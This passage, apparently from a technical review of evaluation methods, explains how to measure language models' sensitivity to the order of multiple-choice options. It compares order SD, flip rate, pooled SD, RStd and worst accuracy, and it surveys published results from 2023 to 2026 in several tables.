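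Real answer keys are in between. AgentVQA reports that always choosing A, B, C or D would score 28%, 27%, 23% and 22%. Suppose a benchmark had this key, and Llama 2 7B had the accuracy shown in the table above for each letter, regardless of which questions had their correct answer there. In the published order, the model would score 0.28 × 66.4 + 0.27 × 30.4 + 0.23 × 36.3 + 0.22 × 23.4, or 40.3%. The other three rotations give 38.3%, 38.4% and 39.4%, for an order SD of 0.8 points.

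The next table compares the designs on a benchmark the size of MMLU. The program that always answers A is a useful extreme case because its answers depend only on the letter.

| How the evaluator reorders the options | Order SD, always answers A | Order SD, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles each question independently | 0.4 | at most 0.4 |
| Rotates all questions together, even answer key | 0 | near 0 |
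| Rotates all questions together, AgentVQA's key | 2.5 | about 0.8 |
| Puts every correct option at one letter | 43.3 | 16.4 |

The same model can therefore have an order SD of almost nothing or of 16 points, depending on how the options are reordered. Shuffling each question's options independently estimates how much a score might have differed if the dataset had listed its options in another random order. Putting every correct option at the same letter is better for detecting a letter preference that holds across questions, but it exaggerates how much order might affect an ordinary score, since few benchmarks have all their correct options at one letter. Rotating all the questions' options together makes the SD depend on the answer key as well as the model, so it is hard to compare across benchmarks.

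AgentVQA's "seeded random permutations" could mean either a fresh shuffle for each question or one permutation shared by all questions. Its standard deviation of 2.0 points across orderings is hard to interpret without knowing which.

### The precision of an SD from a few orderings

An order SD from a handful of random orderings is itself a rough estimate. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, its relative error is about

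1 / √(2(M − 1))

The standard error of the estimated SD is about 41% of the SD for four orderings, 35% for five and 24% for ten. Reducing it to 10% takes 51 orderings. For AgentVQA's five runs, a 95% confidence interval around the SD of 2.0 points extends from 1.2 to 5.7. If one model has an order SD of 1.0 and another has 1.5, each from four random orderings, the difference is not good evidence that the second model is more sensitive to order.

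This error comes from sampling the orderings, so it doesn't apply when the correct option has been tested at all four letters and no other positions remain to sample. It also doesn't apply to the four rotations if those are the only orderings of interest. If the rotations are used to estimate results across all 24 orderings, however, they are a sample of one cycle out of six.

The standard deviation can also include random variation in the model's answers, because many models sample their answers and can respond differently to an identical prompt. Ok and colleagues excluded sampled answers from their main analysis because they mix sensitivity to order with this noise. Setting the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most probable token every time, doesn't always remove the noise. Hanna and Feng used that setting for models hosted by outside companies and still warn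 that some of the changes they recorded may come from the hosting service.

An evaluator can estimate the noise by running one ordering several times. If the noise is about the same size in every ordering, the evaluator can subtract its variance from the variance across orderings. For example, if accuracy has an SD of 1.0 points across orderings and 0.8 points across repeats of one ordering, the SD due to order is √(1.0² − 0.8²), or 0.6 points. This estimate is reliable only if both SDs come from a fair number of runs.

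More orderings also can't remove question-sampling error, the uncertainty from testing only a finite set of questions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) separates similar sources of variation on a mathematics benchmark with 100 question templates and 20 variants of each. One part of the variance comes from differences between templates. The other is the average of q(1 − q) divided by the number of variants, where q is the share of a template's variants that the model gets right. This second part has the same form as the expression for shuffled options, and it is the only part that falls as variants are added. Going from 10 variants per template to 20 reduced the standard error by 3%.

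### Ranges, and gaps between best and worst orderings

Some evaluators report the range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy in their runs. The range is easy to understand, but it tends to grow with the number of orderings, because an extra run can widen it but never narrow it. For normally distributed accuracies, the expected range is about 2.1 times the SD with four orderings, 3.1 times with ten and 3.9 times with 24. A model with an order SD of 0.7 points would therefore have an expected range of about 1.5, 2.2 or 2.7 points, depending only on the number of orderings. Ranges are comparable only between studies that used the same number of orderings, chosen in the same way.

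Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) chose the orderings with knowledge of the correct answers, so the sensitivity gap they measured is different from the range between the worst and best of several benchmark runs. They found gaps of about 13 to 75 points. InstructGPT scored 64.0% on Logical Deduction, a set of three-option puzzles, with a minimum of 24.6% and a maximum of 98.7%.

Goliakova and colleagues note that the 2023 paper gives no exact formula, and they supply an interpretation:

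- Best accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one ordering.
- Worst accuracy is the share that it answers correctly in every ordering.
- The sensitivity gap is best accuracy minus worst accuracy.

The 2023 paper supports this reading, since it describes the gap as made up of "instances where reordering changes the prediction". If so, the ordering is chosen separately for each question. To get 98.7% in one run, an evaluator would have to know which orderings of each puzzle InstructGPT answers correctly, and use one of those.

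The gap between the best and worst cases can be much larger than the variation between ordinary runs. In the earlier benchmark of 1,000 questions, the model answers all 200 questions with p = 0.5 correctly in the best case and incorrectly in the worst, so the gap is 20 points, while the order SD under independent shuffling is 0.7 points. The best case is 14 SDs above the mean, and the probability of reaching it by chance is 0.5 to the power 200, or less than one in 10⁶⁰.

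On abstract algebra, an MMLU subject with 100 questions, GPT-4 scored 57% in the published order, with a minimum of 27% and a maximum of 80%. If those figures cover all 24 orderings, GPT-4 answered 53% of the questions correctly in some orderings and incorrectly in others. By the same calculation, shuffling each question's options independently would then produce an order SD of at most 3.6 points.

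The gap is still useful because it shows how many questions a model gets right only in some orderings, and how much someone who knew the answers could change a score by arranging the options. But it depends on how many orderings are tried, and random answers inflate it. A model that guessed at random each time would get 99.9% of four-option questions right at least once in 24 attempts. The gap is also unreliable when too few orderings are tried. Goliakova and colleagues tested 10 models on 17 tasks and found that a gap based on two random orderings was a very poor guide to how many answers changed across all orderings.

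### A small order SD can hide changing answers

Researchers sometimes take a steady score as evidence that order doesn't matter. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) compared two models' accuracy before and after randomizing the position of the correct option. Average accuracy over six datasets changed by at most 0.32 points for DeepSeek V3 and 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper concludes that randomizing positions doesn't meaningfully affect performance.

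That is reasonable as a statement about the average score, but the models' answers may still have changed. Suppose that on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a new ordering turns 100 correct answers into wrong ones and 97 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy falls by 0.3 points, although almost a fifth of the questions are scored differently. A switch from one wrong option to another doesn't affect accuracy.

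*More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine decision models and measured both the answers and the score. Its reordering test shuffled the options of each question twice. Six of the datasets in that test were ordinal, meaning that the options form a scale, such as levels of toxicity, and three were nominal, with unordered categories such as topics.

On the ordinal datasets, models made the same choice under both shuffled orders on only 58.1% to 78.0% of questions, depending on the model. On the nominal datasets, agreement was at least 95.6%. Yet average accuracy changed by no more than 0.95 points for any model on either type of dataset.

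The two results are less directly comparable than they look. Agreement compares the two shuffled orders with each other, while the change in accuracy compares the original order with the average of the two. Accuracy on the ordinal datasets was only 22% to 29%, so many of the changed answers could have moved from one wrong option to another, rather than gains offsetting losses. With 5,000 questions per dataset, the formula for independent shuffling gives a maximum order SD of 0.7 points on each dataset and 0.3 on the average of six, so the score would have been steady between shuffles even if every answer had been unstable.

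Hanna and Feng found the same pattern under the harsher design, where letter preferences cannot even out as easily. They ran 1,140 MMLU questions in all four rotations and grouped the results by the letter of the correct option, so each group included every question once. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its choice on 22.5% of the questions, but its accuracies at the four letters had an SD of only 0.42 points. Llama 3.1 8B, when told to reason first, changed its choice on 53% of the questions and had an SD of 0.81 points.

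These SDs are about what one would expect if each unstable question had its own favorable letters, unrelated to those of the other questions. Under that assumption, the p(1 − p) formula gives an SD of up to 0.7 points when 22.5% of 1,140 questions change, and up to 1.1 points when 53% change. The small SDs are evidence that the models had little tendency to favor the same letters across these questions. When Llama 3.1 8B answered without reasoning, it changed its choice about as often (55%), but the SD was 5.6 points, far too large to result from unrelated preferences.

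Ok and colleagues prove that a model's accuracies under two cyclic orderings differ by at most the share of questions on which its choice changes. The score must therefore be steady if few choices change, but it can also be steady when many do. For example, the program that always answers A chooses a different option on every question when all the questions rotate together, yet its order SD is zero if the correct answers are spread evenly across the positions.

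Changes can also cancel out when scores are averaged across models. AgentVQA cites its small SD as confirmation that its rankings are stable, but the five accuracies appear to be averages over all five models. If the models' scores moved independently and by similar amounts, a single model's SD would be √5 times as large, or about 4.5 points. Rankings depend on the differences between models, which an average over the models doesn't show.

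If someone needs only a model's total score, it doesn't matter that its changes on individual questions cancel out, as long as future runs choose their orderings in the same way. Scores for parts of a benchmark can vary more because they have fewer questions to even out the changes. Under independent shuffling, the order SD can be at most 0.4 points for MMLU as a whole, but up to 5 points for a subject with 100 questions.

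## Flip rate, letter imbalance and what each measure misses

A score can stay steady while many of the answers behind it change, so researchers also measure the answers themselves. Some measures count how often a model's choice changes when the options are reordered. Others show whether its choices concentrate on particular letters. Several of these measures are standard deviations, so they are easy to confuse with the order SD.

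### Four measures on a small example

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in all four cyclic orderings of its options. Each ordering puts a question's correct option at a different letter. The table shows which letter the model chose each time.

| Question | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | Always picks the correct option |
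| 2 | B | C | D | A | Always picks the same wrong option |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | Always picks the letter A |
| 4 | A | B | C | A | Picks the correct option unless one rival is at A |

The flip rate is the share of questions for which the model's chosen content changes at least once across the orderings. Here it is 50%, because questions 3 and 4 flip. The model always picks A on question 3, but A holds a different option each time. Calculating the flip rate doesn't require an answer key. The rate doesn't depend on how often an answer changes, so question 4, where the answer differs from the usual one in only one ordering, counts as much as question 3.

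Only question 1 is answered correctly in every ordering, so worst accuracy is 25%, while average accuracy is 50%.

The pooled SD measures how unevenly a model uses the letters. Of the 16 answers, 8 are A, 3 are B, 3 are C and 2 are D. An even split would give each letter 25%, and the standard deviation of the actual shares around 25% is 14.7 percentage points. This measure needs no answer key either.

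RStd compares accuracies instead of letter counts. It is 17.7 points here because the model scores 75% when the correct option is at A, 50% at B or C, and 25% at D.

The pooled SD and RStd measure variation across letters, whereas the order SD measures variation across whole runs of a benchmark. The program that always answers A had an order SD of only 0.4 points on MMLU under independent shuffling, but its pooled SD and RStd are both 43.3 points. RStd and the order SD are equal when each run puts every correct option at one letter, because each run then corresponds to a letter.

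Worst accuracy can be far below average accuracy. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that accepts images, on 191 visual questions in every possible ordering. Its average accuracy was 40.3%, but it answered only 14 questions correctly in every ordering, for a worst accuracy of 7.3%. It gave the same wrong answer in every ordering on 19 questions and changed its answer on the other 158. Its average was also only slightly above the 36% expected from random guessing, which was that high because 84 of the questions had only two options.

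### The pooled SD combines two behaviors

Ok and colleagues proved that, under cyclic orderings,

pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew

The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the flipping questions alone. A question whose answer never changes cannot make the shares uneven, because its chosen option appears under each of the K letters exactly once.

Let F be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r. The share of all answers on that letter is then

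f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r)

Subtracting the even share, 1/K, from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K)

Each letter's deviation from an even share is therefore F times its deviation among the flipping questions, and the standard deviation (SD) is multiplied by F too. In the small example, 6 of the 8 answers to flipping questions are A, one is B and one is C. The SD of those letter shares is 29.3 points, and multiplying it by F, which is one half here, gives the pooled SD of 14.7.

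Very different models can have the same pooled SD. Here are two invented ones on a benchmark with four options per question:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 50% | 10% |
| Answers to flipping questions at A, B, C, D | 37%, 21%, 21%, 21% | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Positional skew | 6.9 points | 34.6 points |
| All answers at A, B, C, D | 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% | 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% |
| Pooled SD | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

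Model X changes its answer on half the questions and leans slightly toward A when it does. Model Y changes its answer on only 10% of questions, but nearly always picks A on those. Accuracy can't differ between cyclic orderings by more than the flip rate, so Model X's score can move by at most 50 points and Model Y's by at most 10.

Ok and colleagues found a real case of this. Qwen2.5 72B on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, and Llama 3.2 3B on LogiQA, a four-option test of logic, had nearly the same pooled SD but opposite combinations of flip rate and skew. They also compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions or chat. In 30% of these comparisons, one version had the higher flip rate and the other had the higher pooled SD. The same was true in 16% of the comparisons where both differences were statistically clear.

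The identity holds for any set of orderings in which every option appears equally often at every letter, such as the full set of 24 orderings of four options. A random sample of orderings usually doesn't meet this condition. If a sample of two happens to put Neptune at A both times, a model that always picks Neptune will seem to favor A. With four random orderings, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth. Ok and colleagues give a correction for this that also needs no answer key.

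RStd similarly equals the flip rate F times the standard deviation across letters of h, the accuracy on flipping questions. This is because h is the only term that depends on the letter in the earlier formula for accuracy at a given letter, S + F × h.

The positional skew depends on which letters the model picks when its answers change, whereas h depends on which letters those answers are correct at. If a model switches between two wrong options on a question and always picks A or C, those answers raise the pooled SD but cannot affect RStd, because none of them is correct. The skew and the standard deviation of h nevertheless ranked the combinations of model and benchmark similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

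### Flip rate and RStd can move separately

This split helps to interpret the earlier MMLU results that Hanna and Feng obtained for Llama 3.1 8B with and without reasoning:

| | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 54.7% | 53.3% | −1.5 (−4.6 to 1.6) |
| RStd | 5.6 points | 0.8 points | −4.8 (−5.8 to −3.1) |
| Accuracy, published order | 59.1% | 65.6% | +6.5 (3.5 to 9.5) |

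The standard deviation of h, which is RStd divided by the flip rate, fell from about 10 points to 1.5, while the share of answers that changed hardly moved. A reader who looked only at RStd would have concluded that reasoning had nearly solved the problem, while the flip rate alone would have shown no improvement.

Reasoning does not always have this effect. For GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, the flip rate fell from 20.3% to 13.1% and RStd fell from 2.0 to 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, the flip rate hardly changed and RStd rose from 0.9 to 2.1 points.

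Llama's unchanged flip rate may also be misleading, because some flips have nothing to do with order. Hanna and Feng gave the model 100 MMLU questions four times in the same ordering. It chose the same answer all four times on 90 questions when answering directly, but on only 73 when reasoning first. This random variation raises the flip rate but adds little to RStd, because it doesn't favor any particular letter. With reasoning, the model may have become less sensitive to order but more variable for other reasons, leaving the flip rate about the same.

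The same difficulty affects recent closed models. Ok and colleagues tested three from OpenAI on 535 MMLU questions and compared two calls with the same ordering against two calls with different orderings:

| Model | Flip rate over four orderings | Disagreement, same ordering | Disagreement, different orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
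| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options clearly changed more answers than repeating the original prompt did. Without that comparison, a flip rate of 34% would look like strong sensitivity to order.

### RStd from one ordering can reflect the questions

Researchers often calculate RStd from the published order alone. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the measure, considered counting how often a model picks each letter but decided against it because answer keys can be uneven. With AgentVQA's uneven key, for example, a model that answered every question correctly in the published order would have a pooled SD of 2.5 points without favoring any letter. Its RStd would be zero because it would score 100% at every letter.

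RStd computed from one ordering may partly reflect question difficulty, because questions whose correct answer is A may be harder or easier than those whose correct answer is another letter, as with the cloze scores earlier. Zheng and colleagues assumed that benchmarks place correct options at random, and found that shuffling the options didn't noticeably change RStd. Even with random placement, though, the groups can differ in difficulty by chance.

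In one of Hanna and Feng's methods, the model is given a question with one option at a time, without a letter, and rates how likely that option is to be correct. A program then picks the option with the highest rating. Order and letters cannot influence the result, so a measure of letter preference should ideally be zero. But on the published order of MMLU, RStd was between 2.3 and 3.6 points for the four models they tested.

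Part of the cause was a set of 41 questions whose correct answer was an option such as "all of the above". That answer was at D in 37 of them. A model cannot judge such an option properly without seeing the others. GPT-4.1 mini scored 77.4% on questions with the correct option at D. Once the team removed the 41 questions, that score rose to 82.6%, close to its 83.5% to 86.6% at the other letters. Chance accounts for some of the remaining imbalance. With about 285 questions per letter and an accuracy near 83%, sampling alone would produce an RStd of nearly 2 points.

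Cyclic orderings remove this problem, because the accuracy at every letter then comes from the same questions. Hanna and Feng calculated the RStd values above for Llama, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen this way, so differences in difficulty between groups cannot explain them.

### Accuracy limits the flip rate

A model that is nearly always right has little room to change its answers. With N questions and K cyclic orderings, it gives N × K answers, of which N × K × (1 − accuracy) are wrong. Every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer, because only one option is correct. The number of flipping questions therefore cannot exceed the number of wrong answers, and dividing by N gives

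flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here is the average over all K orderings. With four options, a model with 95% accuracy can have a flip rate of at most 20%. At 75% accuracy or below, the formula allows any flip rate.

Differences in accuracy complicate comparisons of flip rates between benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini had a flip rate of 20.3% on MMLU, where its accuracy was 81.8%, and 6.1% on ARC-Challenge, where its accuracy was 95.8%. With accuracy that high, its flip rate on ARC-Challenge could not have been much above 17%.

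Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy, where −1 would mean that higher accuracy always came with a lower flip rate. The correlation between positional skew and accuracy was only −0.33. The limit could explain the whole relationship between flip rate and accuracy on two-option benchmarks, but not on four-option ones. There, the correlation was still −0.88 among results with accuracy of 75% or less, where the limit has no effect, and −0.94 when the team measured accuracy and flip rate on different questions.

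A likely reason is that a model tends to make errors and change its answers on the same questions, the ones it is uncertain about. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a decision model, reports an average accuracy of 41.6% on the questions where the answer flipped and 78.6% on the others.

Because flip rate is closely linked to accuracy, a strong model's lower flip rate is weak evidence that it handles order unusually well. Comparing models of similar accuracy is more informative. Stable answers are also not always correct. A program that always picked the longest option would have a flip rate of zero however many questions it got wrong.

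### How many orderings the measures need

Testing all 24 orderings of every question takes a lot of compute, so Goliakova and colleagues looked for measures that could predict the flip rate over all 24 from small sets of orderings. They calculated several such measures for 10 models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 17 tasks and compared them with the full flip rate.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the full flip rate that each measure accounts for. The last two columns use K orderings, where K is the number of options (four for most tasks).

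| Measure | Published order and its reverse | Two random orderings | K cyclic orderings | K random orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Worst accuracy | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Average accuracy | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average probability of the correct option | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The flip rate over the cyclic orderings best predicted the full flip rate, although it has an advantage because those orderings are part of the full set. The probability a model assigns to the correct option came fairly close. It did about as well when measured in the published order alone, so an evaluator with access to the probabilities can estimate the flip rate without extra runs. Goliakova and colleagues also looked for a single measure that reflects both the full flip rate and accuracy in the published order, and worst accuracy over the cyclic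 orderings did best.

Two random orderings are too few because they often miss a flip. In the earlier planet question, the model picks Saturn in the 6 orderings with Saturn at A and Neptune in the other 18. Two different orderings drawn at random produce different answers 39% of the time, and four do so 71% of the time. The cyclic orderings always reveal this flip because exactly one of them puts Saturn at A.

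The choice of pair also matters. Reversing four options moves all of them to new letters, whereas 14 of the 23 possible reorderings leave at least one in place. This may be why the published order and its reverse predicted the full flip rate so much better than a random pair. The value of 0.48 comes from one random draw, and another pair could do better or worse, which is a drawback of using random pairs. When Goliakova and colleagues drew 100 random pairs for each task with more than two options, the flip rate was among the measures that varied most from pair to pair.

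For the models that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orderings, the average flip rate was 37.7% over the cyclic orderings and 47.2% over the full set. The results ranked almost identically on both measures, so the cyclic orderings are adequate for comparing models but understate how many answers can change.

The shortfall tends to be larger with more options. In *Maya a1*, two random orderings revealed 77% of the unstable questions with three options, 56% with five and 48% with twelve. Four orderings revealed 92% with five options and 82% with twelve. These figures are probably too high for the longer lists, because the study counted a question as unstable only if its answer changed within five or six orderings.

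Worst accuracy has the opposite error and can be too high when a study tests only some of the orderings. Each additional ordering gives the model another chance to get a question wrong, so the figure can only fall or stay the same. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) therefore treats worst accuracy from K orderings as an upper limit on the value over all orderings. Neither worst accuracy nor the flip rate can be compared between studies that tested different numbers of orderings.

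### Which behavior each measure detects

Four extreme cases on a large four-option benchmark, tested in the cyclic orderings, separate the measures:

| Behavior | Average accuracy | Flip rate | Pooled SD | RStd | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the correct option | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Always picks the same wrong option | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Always answers A | 25% | 100% | 43.3 | 43.3 | 0% |
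| Guesses at random each time | 25% | 98% | about 0 | about 0 | 0.4% |

The flip rate detects changes in a model's answers, but it barely distinguishes a fixed letter preference from random guessing. The pooled SD and RStd detect a preference for the same letters across many questions, and both are near zero for a model that guesses at random. Worst accuracy counts only the questions a model answers correctly in every ordering tested. A low score doesn't show whether the model is consistently wrong or changes its answers when the options are reordered.

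Ok and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy with the flip rate and positional skew, while Hanna and Feng recommend reporting it with the flip rate and RStd. Either set distinguishes all four cases, which no single measure in the table can do.

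## How far scores move, from the models of 2023 to those of 2026

Published figures for the effect of option order range from less than one point to about 75 points. Models have become less sensitive to order since 2023, but much of that range comes from differences in what researchers measured. Some compared the best and worst orderings of each question, some counted the correct answers that became wrong after the options were shuffled, and others compared ordinary accuracy between runs.

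### Best and worst orderings in 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five sets of questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent with the options in their published order, then the lowest and highest accuracy the researchers could get by using the correct answers to choose the order.

| Questions | GPT-4 | Lowest to highest | InstructGPT | Lowest to highest |
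|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (5 options) | 84.3 | 71.7–94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3–91.4 |
| Logical Deduction (3 options) | 92.3 | 84.2–97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6–98.7 |
| Abstract algebra (4 options) | 57.0 | 27.0–80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0–72.0 |
| High school chemistry (4 options) | 71.9 | 48.3–90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3–82.8 |
| Professional law (4 options) | 66.1 | 53.4–78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7–74.3 |

The gap between the lowest and highest scores ranges from 13 to 53 points for GPT-4 and from 43 to 74 points for InstructGPT. An ordinary shuffle would move the score much less, as the earlier calculation for abstract algebra showed.

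GPT-4, the more capable model, had the smaller gap on all five sets. The gaps tended to narrow as accuracy improved, but adding worked examples similar to the test question still left them large.

### Correct answers lost in a shuffle, 2024

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested ten open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, once with the answer options in the published order and twice with them shuffled. They report that all ten models did worse after shuffling, with drops of 6.2% to 27.2%.

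Those drops are not falls in ordinary accuracy. They come from a stricter measure, which credits a question only if the model answers it correctly in both the published order and a shuffled one:

score = average of V₀ × Vⱼ over all questions and shuffles

V₀ is 1 if the model is right in the published order and 0 if it is wrong, and Vⱼ is the same for shuffle j. The product V₀Vⱼ can never exceed V₀, so this score cannot be higher than the original accuracy, even if ordinary accuracy rises in both shuffled runs. Random guessing would get about 25% in every run but only 6.25% on the stricter measure, a relative drop of 75%.

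The percentages are also relative to the original score. They equal the share of a model's originally correct answers that turned wrong in an average shuffle. Four of the ten models show the range:

| Model | Published order | Right in both runs | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 12.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.0% | 58.8% | 14.8% |
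| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 27.2% |

Llama 3 8B Instruct kept more of its correct answers than Llama 2 70B, an older model almost nine times its size.

The losses were larger on problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, ranging from 10.5% to 42.9%. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as ascending numbers, and shuffling removes that order. Some of the losses may therefore come from the missing order rather than from a bias toward any letter or position.

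In 2024, option order could also change ordinary accuracy a lot. In *Lost in the Logic* (2024), GPT-3.5 answered logic games from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with the correct option placed at each of five letters in turn. In some settings with worked examples, accuracy averaged 30% when the correct option was at E and 17% at A.

### Moving every correct option together, 2025

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) of Nvidia applied the same design to nine open models on MMLU-Pro and AGIEval. They measured the placement range, the gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy as all the correct options move from letter to letter. The AGIEval set had 2,340 questions from standardized exams, with up to five options each.

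They also ran the models five times in one fixed order with random sampling (temperature 0.7). The last column gives the range across those runs, in points, for comparison.

| Model | AGIEval, letters varied | MMLU-Pro, letters varied | MMLU-Pro, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 3.4 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
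| Llama 3 70B | 3.3 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 6.1 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 29.2 | 12.6 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 7.6 | 13.7 | 0.5 |

The paper's abstract reports differences of up to 6.1 points on AGIEval, the figure for Yi-1.5 34B. Scores changed more for two other models, including Mistral Nemo, whose score changed by almost five times as much.

The MMLU-Pro ranges cover ten letters and the AGIEval ranges only four placements, which by itself tends to make the MMLU-Pro ranges wider. But random variation cannot explain the MMLU-Pro ranges. Pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 405B matched 83.1% of the time when the letters varied and 83.3% when only the sampling did. Yet its accuracy moved by 4.8 points in the first case and 0.3 in the second, because a preference for certain letters pushes many answers in the same direction.

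### Small and large models in 2026

Hanna and Feng provide a baseline for small models answering without written reasoning. The table gives accuracy and flip rate over the cyclic orderings, in percent, on their 1,140 MMLU questions and on 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 95.8 | 6.1 |
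| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 94.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 77.2 | 30.0 |

Even the steadiest of the four changed its choice at least once on a fifth of the MMLU questions.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published placement ranges for a much wider span of sizes, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They used all of MMLU, with the models' thinking modes off, and compared direct answers with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. These are the ranges in points, without worked examples:

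| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B (mixture of experts) | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The paper concludes that larger models are much less affected, but the results without reasoning support this only weakly. The smallest model's score moved most, but the scores of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 both moved further than that of the smaller Qwen3-8B, nearly twice as far in Qwen3-235B's case. Reasoning had a clearer effect than size. With it, the scores of all eight models moved by about 5 points or less.

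A model with a small range in English can have a large one in another language. The team repeated the step-by-step test on 1,425 questions each in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4's range stayed within 3.4 points in all four, but GPT-5.2's reached 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B's reached 29.5 in Arabic.

Li and colleagues also describe models with an extended thinking mode as nearly unaffected by option order. They tested that mode on multiple-choice questions in only two models, both from DeepSeek, and one of them was already close to uniform with the step-by-step prompt.

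### Reordering compared with repetition

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, separated the effect of option order from random variation in a model's answers. They gave each model every question with the options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. They then gave it every question eight times in the original order.

The study covers 20 models. Six are ordinary language models, all run at low reasoning effort: GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash. Two are versions of Jev, a proprietary decision model, and other developers built the remaining twelve to behave like Jev. The main collection has 1,700 questions with 4 to 32 options each, 1,200 from the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA and 500 from the law benchmark LEXam.

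Accuracy hardly changed across the eight presentations. The six language models scored between about 56% and 72%, and no model's score varied by more than 2.6 points. Their individual answers changed more. GPT-6.1-sol got six more questions right in the reversed order than in the original, but it changed its answer on 170 questions.

Song and colleagues counted the initially correct answers that turned wrong at least once in the seven later requests. Gupta and colleagues measured the same quantity, but each answer had only one chance to turn wrong instead of seven. The table gives the loss in percent.

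| Model | Original order repeated | Options reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 9.2 | 27.0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 | 0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1 | 48.0 |

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash lost the most correct answers of the six language models, but nearly all of those losses occurred without reordering. Jev and its imitators show the opposite pattern. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 gave the same answer all eight times when the order stayed fixed, but lost almost a quarter of its correct answers when the order changed.

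The share of questions on which a model chose at least two different options shows the same contrast. Reordering the options raised that share, compared with repeating the same order, by 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points for the six language models, by about 26 points for Jev and by 36 to 69 points for the imitators. When a current language model's answer changes between two orderings, it would often have changed even if the order had stayed the same. The decision models give highly repeatable answers when the order is fixed but are much more sensitive to reordering.

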